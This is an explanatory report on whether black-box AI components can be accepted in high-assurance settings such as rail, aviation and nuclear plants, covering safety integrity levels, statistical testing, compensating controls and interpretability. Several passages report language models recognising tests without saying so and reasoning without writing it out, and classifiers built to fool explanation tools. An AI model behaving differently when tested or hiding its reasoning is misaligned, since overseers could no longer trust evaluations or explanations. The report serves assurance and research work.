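# Black-box AI components in high-assurance settings: when exceptions can be justified and which compensating controls apply

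## What is a high-assurance setting, and what makes an AI component a black box?

A black-box component is one whose behaviour people can observe but whose inner workings they cannot examine or cannot understand. Most modern AI components are black boxes. A neural network, the type of program behind today's image recognition and language models, acquires its behaviour by training on data. Training produces a very long list of numbers, called weights, and reading them does not explain why the network gave a particular output.

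A high-assurance setting is one where a failure would do so much harm that people need good reason to believe it will be very rare before the system goes into service. Examples include reactor protection, flight control and railway signalling. That confidence has traditionally relied on inspection, in which people examine a component's design, code or development records to find out why it behaves as it does. A black-box AI component cannot be understood this way, so engineers in these fields normally reject it. An organisation can also make an exception and add other safeguards in place of the missing inspection.

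The pressure to make exceptions comes from what AI can do. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultants' report for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, describes possible uses ranging from predicting when plant equipment needs maintenance to cleaning up decommissioned sites with robots. It also describes obstacles, including vague specifications and opaque decision-making.

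### Assurance as a bound on failure

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, call a system assured when there are good reasons to believe that it will not do certain harmful things, or will do them very rarely. They want "rarely" expressed as a number. By this definition, a more reliable component is not automatically more assured, because a team could halve a network's error rate and still have no justified claim about how high the rate is. This number is a frequency because risk combines how bad a harm is with how often it happens. Engineers can seldom make a plane crash less severe, so they try to make crashes rarer.

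Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that weak assurance supports a claim of about one failure in a thousand (10⁻³), modest assurance one in a million (10⁻⁶) and strong assurance one in a billion (10⁻⁹). For dangers to humanity as a whole, they propose an "exceptional" grade of one in a trillion (10⁻¹²). They call these figures speculative, since the right figure for a real system depends on how many copies are in use, what people use them for and what harm a failure does.

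The figure of one in a billion comes from aviation. Under the rules for commercial aeroplanes, a catastrophic failure, meaning one that prevents continued safe flight and landing, should not be expected during the whole operational life of all aeroplanes of a type. A modern type makes between 100 million and a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, so this requirement works out to roughly one failure in a billion hours of flight.

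The safety target for self-driving cars may be similar to the one for aircraft. The United States has a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles driven, or about three per ten million hours at an average of 30 miles an hour. Bloomfield and Rushby think the public may want self-driving cars to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than that, and a hundredfold improvement would bring the target close to the aviation figure.

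Safety engineers express these rates in two ways. Guidance from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, separates low-demand systems, which have to act no more than about once a year, from those that act more often or continuously. For a low-demand system, such as an emergency shutdown system, engineers use the probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that it fails when it has to act. For a system that works continuously, such as a flight control computer, they use the number of dangerous failures per hour.

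Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, gives a worked case. Take a shutdown function with a pfd of 0.005, so that it fails at most once in 200 demands, and suppose that a demand arises once a year. The frequency of the hazardous event is the demand rate multiplied by the pfd:

1 per year × 0.005 = 0.005 per year, or once in 200 years.

Without the shutdown function the event would happen every year, so the function has reduced its frequency by a factor of 200.

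### How standards grade the evidence

IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety functions that rely on electronics and software, divides these figures into four safety integrity levels (SILs). The concept covers both random hardware failures and systematic failures, such as software faults (IEC, 2022).

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
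| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A claim is easy to misread when its unit is missing. One dangerous failure in a million hours is on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2, but one failure in a million demands is ten times stricter than the lowest pfd in the table. Lundteigen notes that practitioners regard a pfd below one in 100,000 as unrealistic for a single safety function. Some industries rule out SIL 4 for the same reason, although many railway signalling functions are rated SIL 4.

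A SIL also determines how much work the developers must do and show. Failure figures give an engineer little guidance on how to write software, and Lundteigen points out that they omit some types of failure and depend on uncertain data and models. Each level therefore has its own requirements for hardware design, programming methods, tools and procedures. Developers must document every step at all four levels, but with low effort at SIL 1 and high effort at SIL 4. The standard makes no recommendation about automated checks for error-prone uses of a programming language at SIL 1 and 2, but strongly recommends them at SIL 3 and 4. Lundteigen interprets the current edition, from 2010, as not permitting AI in safety functions.

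Aviation software has a similar set of levels in DO-178C, the standard that certification authorities in the United States and Europe recognise. Its design assurance levels run from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software whose failure has no effect on safety. At higher levels, developers must meet more objectives, and someone other than the author must verify more of them. Bloomfield and Rushby place levels C and D, along with SILs 1 to 3, in the weak-to-modest part of their scale.

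Someone then has to bring the evidence together, usually in an assurance case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe or secure for a stated use. The main claim might be that a signalling function wrongly lets a train into an occupied section less than once in 100 million hours. Smaller claims support the main one, and each is supported by further claims or by evidence such as test results, measurements and analyses.

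Bloomfield and Rushby list what the case for a conventional system must establish. The requirements must be the right ones, so that a system that meets them is safe in its surroundings. The specification must capture the requirements, and the implementation must satisfy the specification. Anything in the implementation that nobody asked for must also do no unacceptable harm, a property they call innocuity. In their example, a programmer installs a whole mathematical library to get a few trigonometric functions. Much of this case assumes that somebody can inspect the implementation and trace each part to a purpose.

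### Three kinds of opacity

The standard analysis, sociologist Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), distinguishes three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies and states, most people's inability to read code, and the mismatch between how machine learning works and how people reason. The second matters less in a high-assurance setting, because an assessor can hire people who read code. Remote services add another problem, since the component may change after someone has assessed it. Secrecy, the opacity of machine learning itself, and unannounced changes each need a different remedy.

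Secrecy is mainly a commercial problem, which a buyer with enough bargaining power can solve by contract. Suppose a railway wants to buy a camera unit that detects obstacles on the track, but the manufacturer keeps the code, training data and test records secret. The railway can refuse to sign until the manufacturer agrees to show them to an assessor under a confidentiality agreement.

Suppose the manufacturer hands over everything, including the neural network's weights. The assessor can copy the network, run it and inspect every weight, and still be unable to explain why it treats a plastic sheet on the rails as harmless and a fallen branch as an obstacle. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, this is because developers arrive at the behaviour of such systems by experiment, over a large but limited set of examples, and never write it down as a design. Lundteigen adds that the training data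 serve as the specification, so the reviewer has no explicit text to check the network against. A contract cannot solve this, because the manufacturer does not have the explanation either. Any remedy has to be technical, whether it makes the network easier to understand or puts protection around it.

A component that passed every test can later change without notice. For example, a control room might send its alarm messages to a language model on a provider's servers and get back a summary. The operator tests the service in March. In May the provider puts a new version at the same address, so the March results describe a version no longer in use. A contract can help again, this time by fixing the version and requiring notice before any change. The operator could also run a copy on its own machines and confirm with a digital fingerprint that the file stays the same, though neither measure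 makes the model's internal workings easier to understand.

Adelard's consultants consider a related case, a system that keeps learning while it operates. Assuring such a system would require showing that every possible change in its behaviour is safe. They judge this infeasible in most cases and limit most of their analysis to systems that stop learning before deployment. Customers who use a remote model are in much the same position if the provider may replace it at will, even if the model doesn't learn during use.

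A single product can be opaque in all of these ways. A commercial language model accessed over the internet often has secret weights that even its developers cannot fully explain, and the version a customer uses may be gone next month. A buyer who negotiates access to the weights solves only part of the problem.

### Exceptions and compensating controls

An exception is a recorded decision to accept a component that does not meet a normal assurance requirement. For example, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) catalogue of safeguards for federal computer systems, allows exceptions to its control CM-7(8). This control prohibits machine code that comes without source code or from suppliers who offer little or no warranty, because such software may be hard to review, repair or extend, and may have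 no owner to repair it. An agency may make an exception only when its mission or operations give it a compelling need and the authorizing official, a federal employee who is accountable for the risks of operating the system, approves. A less strict control, CM-7(7), lets such code run in a confined environment if designated people approve.

The rule is aimed at secrecy. A supplier who delivers the source code and all the weights has arguably complied with it, even though this makes the network no easier to understand.

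NIST's glossary entry *compensating controls* defines them as controls that an organisation uses in place of those in a baseline and that provide "equivalent or comparable protection for a system or organization". A baseline is the standard set of controls for a system of a given impact level. Under NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations*, an organisation may use a substitute when the normal control is technically infeasible, is not cost-effective or would hinder its mission, and when it still needs the protection. It should look for a substitute in NIST's own catalogue first. It must explain how the substitute meets the requirement and why it could not implement the original, then assess and accept the substitute's risks.

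In one of NIST's examples, a small organisation that cannot divide sensitive duties between several people may use more frequent audits, targeted training or stricter personnel screening instead. One missing control may need several substitutes, and NIST states that organisations do not use them to avoid a requirement. Under supply-chain guidance in myctrl.tools' *CM-7(8) Binary Or Machine Executable Code*, the official should approve software without source code only if the enterprise has assessed the supply-chain risks and put compensating controls in place against them.

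This vocabulary comes from computer security, but safety engineers have a close equivalent. Lundteigen explains that when a safety function is temporarily out of service, the operator must put alternative measures in place and monitor them until the function returns. A black-box AI component poses a harder problem because the missing inspection may never become possible. Before anyone can call a substitute "comparable" to inspection, someone has to state what inspection would have shown.

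### The component and the system around it

Most exceptions depend on the difference between a component and the system that contains it. A component is an identifiable part, such as a sensor, a program or a trained network. The system is all the parts that together do the job, often including people. A component can fail without the system failing. For example, if an obstacle detector breaks down and the train brakes to a halt, passengers are late but unhurt. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that a fault in one part produces an error, which is an incorrect value somewhere in the system's internal state, and that the error leads to failure only if nothing detects and corrects it in time.

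A claim about the system can therefore be much stronger than any claim about the component. The "credit" an assurance case takes for a part is how far the top claim depends on that part working properly. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a range, from cases that take no credit for the AI component and depend wholly on what surrounds it to cases that take full credit and require confidence in the component itself. SILs fit this approach because engineers assign them to particular safety functions, never to a system as a whole. The same network could be part of a SIL 4 function in one design and play no part in any safety function in another.

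A system can also fail when every component works as specified, because the parts interact in a way that nobody foresaw. Bloomfield and Rushby count Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 crashes involving the MCAS flight-control software among failures of this type, or of a mixed type in which a component fault sets off the larger failure. They often trace the cause to a system boundary drawn too narrowly, which includes the machine and its immediate users but leaves out the organisation and society in which it operates. For nuclear sites, Adelard accordingly recommends that analysts study the whole "AI-modulated system" before the hazards of the AI component.

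## Why are components that cannot be inspected refused, and why is testing not enough?

Inspection lets an assessor draw conclusions about situations that nobody has tested. Suppose an assessor reads a braking program and sees that it compares the train's speed with a limit and applies the brakes whenever the speed is higher. The assessor then knows what the program will do at every speed, including untested ones. Someone who can only run the program has to estimate what it will do at speeds they haven't tried.

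### What inspection supplies

The case for a conventional system must establish several points, and Bloomfield and Rushby treat three of them as verification tasks: the specification meets the requirements (intent), the implementation meets the specification (correctness), and everything else in the implementation is harmless (innocuity). None of these tasks can be completed for a learned component, such as the camera unit that looks for obstacles on a railway track.

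Intent fails because there is no real specification to check. The railway might require the train to stop for any person on the line and for anything that could derail it. A specification would have to define "obstacle" in terms of what the camera receives, and nobody knows how to write that definition, so the developers collect labelled pictures instead. An assessor could check whether a written definition covers a person lying down. The assessor can also search the pictures for people lying down, but finding some does not show what the network learned from them. The labels may also be poor. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that training sets are so large that developers often have another AI system label them.

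Correctness cannot be shown because nobody can trace a clause of the specification to the part of the network that carries it out. Developers hope that a network that does well on its training examples will also handle similar ones correctly, but Bloomfield and Rushby know of no strong method that guarantees this. Researchers have made a network change its answer completely by altering images too slightly for a person to notice, and small stickers on real traffic signs have had the same effect.

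To establish innocuity, a reviewer of ordinary software looks for code that no requirement explains, then removes it or shows that it does no harm. A neural network's weights are not divided into labelled parts that a reviewer could remove. Researchers have begun to link groups of artificial neurons to particular concepts, but Bloomfield and Rushby judge that this work is still some way from the understanding that assurance needs. The problem is worst for general-purpose language models. An operator who installs one to summarise alarms also installs its ability to write code and give medical advice, and has no reliable way to remove these abilities.

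A component may still be very reliable when the assessor cannot perform any of the three tasks on it, but the assessor lacks the usual grounds for believing so. The obvious substitute is to test it.

### How much testing a low failure rate needs

Suppose that a component fails on each demand with probability p, and that one demand does not affect the next. The chance that it gets through n demands without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives

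(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. If the true pfd were higher than 3/n, a perfect run of n demands would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. Statisticians therefore call 3/n the 95% upper confidence bound. To support a pfd of one in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 demands without a failure.

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the testers would need about 47,000 demands. In a safety system they would probably also repair the fault, and the repair could introduce a new one. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) say that the only way to regain confidence after a repair is to run the software for a long time without seeing a failure.

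The same arithmetic applies to systems that run continuously, with hours in place of demands. Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that supporting the aviation figure of one failure in a billion hours would take about a billion hours of testing, or 115,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take more than a century.

Even a billion hours without failure would give only weak evidence of reliability. Littlewood and Strigini use Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a degree of belief and revises it as evidence arrives. They show that an assessor who starts with no opinion and then sees t₀ hours without failure should put the chance of surviving another t hours at t₀/(t₀ + t). When t equals t₀, the chance is one half, so a billion hours without failure would justify only a 50% chance of surviving the next billion. The 3/n rule requires three billion hours, or about 340,000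 years.

The figures for road vehicles are similar. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives one fatal event in ten billion miles as a plausible target for self-driving cars. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating that rate would require 30 billion miles without a death. At the time, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven a little over 20 million miles on public roads.

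Butler and Finelli (1993) reached the same conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They began with life testing, in which engineers run specimens under working conditions and record only whether and when each one fails. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight has an average time to failure of ten billion hours. Engineers would wait an average of over a million years to see one failure if they tested one specimen, and 114 years if they tested 10,000.

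Butler and Finelli also asked whether testers could save time by fixing each fault as it appeared and projecting the improvement forward. They used records of six programs from an earlier experiment. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six stages of debugging. A flight controller that handles ten inputs a second would need a failure probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. On the fitted trend, the program would reach that level after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs, the projected time to find the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

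Testing finds common faults early. The remaining faults are rarer, so each takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

### What prior confidence adds

Authorities certify commercial aircraft without testing them for 115,000 years. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that inspection gives assessors confidence that the software contains few or no faults, and software with no faults will not fail however long it runs. Testing then only has to address the possibility that the inspection missed a fault.

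Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) quantifies this combination. Ordinary Bayesian statistics requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before testing begins. Zhao and colleagues argue that assessors can rarely justify that much detail. When tests produce few or no failures, the unjustified detail can strongly influence the result. CBI requires only a partial statement, such as "I am 90% confident that the pfd is below one in a million". Infinitely many distributions fit such a statement, and CBI uses the one that gives the least favourable result.

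Let θ be the assessor's prior confidence that the pfd is no higher than some very small value ε, and let p be the less demanding figure that the assessor wants to claim. The least favourable distribution places all the remaining doubt just above p, where a violation of the claim is hardest to detect. After n demands without failure, the assessor's confidence that the pfd is no higher than p is at least

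θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Suppose that ε is one in a million, p is one in 10,000, and the assessor wants to end up 95% confident. An assessor who starts 90% confident needs about 7,500 demands without failure, one who starts 50% confident needs just under 30,000, and one who starts 10% confident needs about 52,000. If the assessor cannot justify any prior confidence, θ is zero and the formula gives zero for every value of n, so a longer test does not help with this method.

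Bloomfield and Rushby give a rule of thumb for software that assessors have inspected thoroughly. If they are 95% confident that it has no faults, then n hours without failure make another 10n hours without failure likely. To see why, let y be the chance that a faulty version would get through the first n hours. With a constant failure rate, it would get through all 11n hours with probability y¹¹. The chance of a further 10n good hours is therefore

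(0.95 + 0.05y¹¹) / (0.95 + 0.05y).

This is at least about 96% for any value of y. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives n/(n + 10n), or about 9%, for an assessor with no opinion about the same system beforehand. The test record is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from what the assessor could justify before seeing it.

This is the main technical reason for refusing black-box components. Inspection is also the usual source of the prior confidence that allows a feasible amount of testing to support a strong claim. Without that confidence, even a perfect test record supports a far weaker one.

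Prior confidence could come from elsewhere, such as the developer's track record. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded in all of n past projects, an assessor with no other information should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 92% after ten successes. They consider this optimistic because it assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and software engineers have no accepted way to measure that resemblance. A past project also counts as a success only if its product reached the required reliability, which can take a very long period of service to establish.

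Zhao and colleagues suggest a more promising approach, which is to draw the prior confidence from the equipment around the network. A self-driving car usually has a simple safety subsystem that can stop it, and engineers may be able to build that subsystem without machine learning and verify it in the ordinary way. The claim is then about the whole car.

Conventional software partly shares this problem. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that any method then available could validate ultra-high reliability in complex software. Aviation guidance of the time set no numerical limit on software errors because no way of estimating them was trustworthy enough. Bloomfield and Rushby are more confident, citing the safety record of certified aircraft. The case against black boxes is therefore that an uninspected network starts with much less evidence of reliability than inspected software, which has an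 imperfect prior from inspection and a good service record.

### What a test record takes for granted

The calculations so far assume that the tests represent real use. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, this requires testers to draw demands at random from the real pattern of use, reproduce the real environment and judge every outcome correctly. The system and its surroundings must also stay as they were during the test. These conditions are hard to meet for any software, and AI makes each of them harder.

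A network's failure rate can vary greatly with conditions, so it is very important to test it on a realistic mixture of them. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) ran an object detector on 10,000 images of road scenes. It found about 65% of the nearly 25,000 people in them, a sample large enough to make the figure look precise. In fog at dawn or dusk, the detector found 5 out of 22. Twenty-two cases are too few to establish the rate in fog, but they suggest that a foggy route would be much more dangerous than the average implies. The images contained only one truck in fog at night, and the detector missed it.

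Some events are so strange that no test plan would include them. Bloomfield and Rushby cite an accident in San Francisco in which a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw them under a self-driving taxi, which dragged them several yards.

Small differences between inputs can also change a neural network's output, so a tester who tries one picture of a branch on the line cannot safely assume that a slightly darker picture would give the same result. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) therefore combines estimates of how often each region of possible inputs comes up in use with estimates of how often small changes within that region produce a wrong answer.

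Testers may also disagree about what counts as a failure. It is easy to tell whether an emergency valve has failed, because it either closes or does not. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, examine a harder case, a safety monitor in a car that either allows a manoeuvre or intervenes. If the monitor brakes and no accident follows, analysts cannot tell from the log whether the braking was necessary. They have to simulate what would have happened without it, and the simulation may be wrong. Salako and Muhammad also show that if the log does not separate false alarms from missed hazards, even an assessor who tries to be cautious can make dangerously optimistic claims.

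Successive outputs are also linked, so 1,000 camera frames of the same scene are not 1,000 separate demands. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. Bloomfield and Rushby recount that in the last 5.6 seconds its software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle, "other" and "unknown", and so never determined where she was heading. Scoring each label separately would have missed this failure, because it lay in how the labels changed over time.

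Evidence loses much of its value when conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that stays in one city as winter turns to summer. Even if the assessor is 90% confident that summer driving is no more dangerous for the car, 1,000 winter scenarios without failure replace only about 120 summer ones. The car itself does not change in this example. If its network were retrained, the assessor would also have to judge whether the new network is at least as safe as the old one, and could not do so by inspecting the changes.

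Some language models also show signs of recognising tests. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, a perfect test record supports an upper limit only on its failure rate under test. Its failure rate in use could be much higher, and more tests of the same kind would not reveal the difference. This concern hardly arises for a small network that labels camera images.

A partial remedy is to run the component in what Herd and colleagues call shadow mode, where it receives live data but its outputs have no effect on safety. Using real inputs helps make the sample realistic and makes it harder for the component to recognise that it is being tested. Shadow mode suits an obstacle detector, because the detector's labels do not change what the camera sees next. It suits an AI agent less well, because an agent's actions normally change the situation it faces next.

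### Can a statistical certificate replace inspection?

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a way to certify a network without access to its internals. A public authority first decides what failure probability is acceptable and which disturbances the network must withstand, such as glare or a scratched lens. The developer then selects images that the network classifies correctly and applies many random disturbances to each. A tool called RoMA records how confident the network becomes in its leading wrong answer and uses the spread of these scores to estimate the chance that a disturbance would change the classification. A second tool, gRoMA, averages the results over all the images and adds a margin for sampling error.

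Their example is an emergency braking system with a limit of one in a billion and 99% confidence. They explain that the developer can calculate the number of samples in advance from Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average can stray from its true value, but they do not give the number. For a margin of 10⁻⁹, the inequality requires

n = ln(100) / (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images.

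A plain count with no failures would support the same limit at the same confidence with

n = ln(100) / 10⁻⁹ ≈ 4.6 × 10⁹ images.

The certificate thus needs 500 million times as many images as the plain count. At a million images a second, the plain count would take 77 minutes and the certificate about 73,000 years. The gap arises because Hoeffding's inequality covers any values between zero and one, and doesn't take into account that almost all of these values should be very close to zero. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the bound is very conservative.

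A better formula could reduce the number of images, but other problems would remain. The developer samples only images that the network already classifies correctly, so the certificate measures how stable correct answers are and leaves out pedestrians the network misses from the start. The limit is also set per hour, at one failure in a billion hours, while the tools estimate a probability per disturbed image. At ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour, the limit per image would have to be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ if every wrong answer counted as a failure.

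RoMA also assumes that the confidence scores follow a bell curve, if necessary after a mathematical adjustment. In an earlier experiment with networks of 300 neurons, its estimates came within 1% of the exact probabilities. That accuracy is useful when failures are common, but it is little evidence about one-in-a-billion events, which lie in the extreme tail of the curve. Levy and Perl present the braking system as a proof of concept and leave a full trial on a deployed system to future work.

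The proposal is more practical when the failure limit is less strict. For a limit of one in 1,000, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 2.3 million images and the plain count about 4,600. The first stage is useful whatever the limit, because it requires an authority to state publicly how much failure it will accept.

### Building confidence through gradual deployment

Aircraft makers cannot test for a whole fleet's lifetime, so part of the evidence has to come from service. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) gives the example of the Airbus A320 family, which had made over 62 million flights by then. An aircraft type might make up to a billion flights in its life but only about 1,000 test flights before certification. At first, however, the certification authority needs confidence only in the first six months of service, when few aircraft are flying. If those months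 pass without failure, they support a claim about the next six months with a larger fleet, and the same reasoning applies to each later period.

Bloomfield and Rushby call this bootstrapping, and combine it with the tenfold rule. If the first year of service amounts to 100,000 hours, 10,000 hours of testing are enough, provided inspection has already given the assessors strong confidence. If exposure grew tenfold at each step, five steps would take it from 10,000 hours to a billion.

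Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in self-driving car safety, objects to this process when it rests only on tests and accumulated experience. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, he accepts it when it starts from justified prior confidence. The earlier arithmetic supports his view, because an assessor with no prior confidence would give each tenfold step only a 9% chance of passing without failure. The first passengers and passers-by would therefore, in effect, be taking part in the test.

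He also points out that early users bear more risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby agree, but consider this ethically sound as long as the assessors show at the outset that the initial risk is tolerable. Experience then lowers the estimated risk further. Their reply works for an inspected aircraft but not for a black box, because assessors lack the evidence to show that its initial risk is tolerable.

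Koopman and Wagner had already described this circular problem in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020). Only large-scale deployment can settle how safe a self-driving car is, but the uncertainty is too great to justify deployment with high confidence. They propose basing the deployment decision on a combination of validation, engineering rigour, feedback after deployment and safety culture. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) reports that Bishop and colleagues consider some bootstrapping inevitable and use CBI to limit the risk at each stage. Each stage of deployment depends on a cautious estimate of the chance of no failures over a limited period ahead.

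Robotaxi companies are already expanding in steps. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Boyd and colleagues, 2026) reports that Waymo had opened its service to the public in ten American cities by early 2026 and planned to launch in London. Each new city adds experience but also changes the environment, so the miles driven earlier are weaker evidence of safety there.

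Service experience also helps because it reveals faults. In commercial aviation, operators report incidents promptly, investigators look for the causes, and the authority can order corrections or ground a fleet. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet much safer in the long run, even if the fleet keeps flying in the meantime and some repairs are imperfect. The benefit is less certain for a neural network. Its developers often cannot locate a fault, so they retrain the network, which may change its answers in situations it used to handle correctly.

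### Where testing and service history are enough

At modest reliability levels, tests and service records can support a claim without inspection. The table applies the 3/n rule to the weakest failure figure in each safety integrity level. It leaves out the development work that each level also requires.

| Level | Pfd to support | Demands without failure | Dangerous failures per hour to support | Hours without failure | Time with 1,000 copies |
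|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻¹ | 30 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 12 days |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻² | 300 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 4 months |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3.4 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 34 years |

Testing is most feasible for functions that act on demand. Butler and Finelli found that if a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could demonstrate reliability even in the aviation range in about 1.3 years. They warned that each test of a slow system usually takes much longer than a tenth of a second, and that testers also have to check whether every answer is right.

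A neural network can process 30,000 stored track scenes very quickly, but collecting 30,000 separate scenes that represent the real line and labelling them correctly is slow. This is one reason to treat a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of about one in 10,000 as a practical limit for testing alone. British nuclear guidance in the early 1990s allowed no better claim for any safety-critical software.

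IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can measure software reliability in some meaningful cases but probably not in all.

For continuous functions, a large fleet of identical copies could support a claim of about one dangerous failure in a million hours, provided the version stays fixed, the operating domain stays stable, and someone notices every failure. An obstacle detector installed on 1,000 trains and left unchanged could meet these conditions. A remote language model would have difficulty meeting them. If its provider replaced it every three months, nearly 1,400 copies would have to run day and night to collect three million failure-free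 hours before the next version arrived.

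## Can explanation tools, formal proofs or training records open the box far enough?

If nobody can inspect a network in the ordinary way, an assessor can look for prior confidence in tools that explain single outputs, research on what the network's parts do, mathematical proofs about its behaviour, or records of how its developers trained it.

### Explanations of single outputs

A feature attribution scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to the output. For an image, the scores usually appear as a heat map. The simplest method, occlusion, covers one part of the image at a time and records how far the network's confidence falls. Gradient methods calculate how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. A part's Shapley value, a measure from game theory, is the average difference that part makes when the parts are added back in every possible order.

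These methods can disagree about the same picture. Suppose a track camera sees a branch and its shadow. The network's confidence that there is an obstacle is 0.1 with both covered, and 0.9 when it can see the branch, the shadow or both. Covering only the branch changes nothing, because the shadow is still visible, and covering only the shadow changes nothing either. Occlusion therefore gives both parts a score of zero. In the Shapley calculation, whichever part comes first adds 0.8 and the other adds nothing, so each part scores

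(0.8 + 0) / 2 = 0.4.

Both calculations are correct, but the assessor cannot tell from either set of scores that a shadow with no branch would set off the detector. Calculating the Shapley scores nevertheless required running that case.

Some attribution methods hardly depend on what the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, erased everything that trained networks had learned by replacing their weights with random numbers. Plain gradient maps changed, as they should, but some other popular methods produced nearly the same heat maps as before. Slack and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that a supplier could also deliberately make explanations misleading. They built classifiers that discriminated by race on real records but not on the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP, two common explanation tools, generate, so the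 tools' explanations made the classifiers look unbiased.

A language model can explain its answers, but its written reasoning may leave out what drove them. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic found its Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to get the explanation from the model's internal state instead. One copy of the model turns a list of internal values, called activations, into a text description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activations from the text alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt values are close to the originals, but does not directly reward descriptions for being true.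 The method still helped in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release, where it revealed cases in which the model recognised a test without saying so. The researchers confirmed these findings by independent methods.

Explanations like these work on very large models, but each covers only one input. They are better at finding faults than at ruling them out. An auditor can follow up a suspicious explanation with more tests, but reassuring explanations, however many there are, cover only the inputs that somebody chose to explain.

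### Reading the network's parts

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what a network's parts compute and how they combine. The natural parts to study are neurons, the small units that each produce one number. But many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image network, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons to give each concept its own will use the same neurons for unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore trained a second model to separate the concepts, and studied that model in place of the original.

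*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues that the field misread this evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, retrained the image network in question with ordinary architectural improvements but the same size and training data. The share of neurons in the last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99 to 100%. Preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B suggest that, counting positive and negative activations separately, roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and about 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

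A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested such descriptions on another open model. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and a second model used it to predict whether the neuron would fire on a passage. Its predictions were right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. The researchers also switched neurons off and replaced their activity with a simulation based on the descriptions. This repaired 73% of the damage that a simulation could have repaired. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

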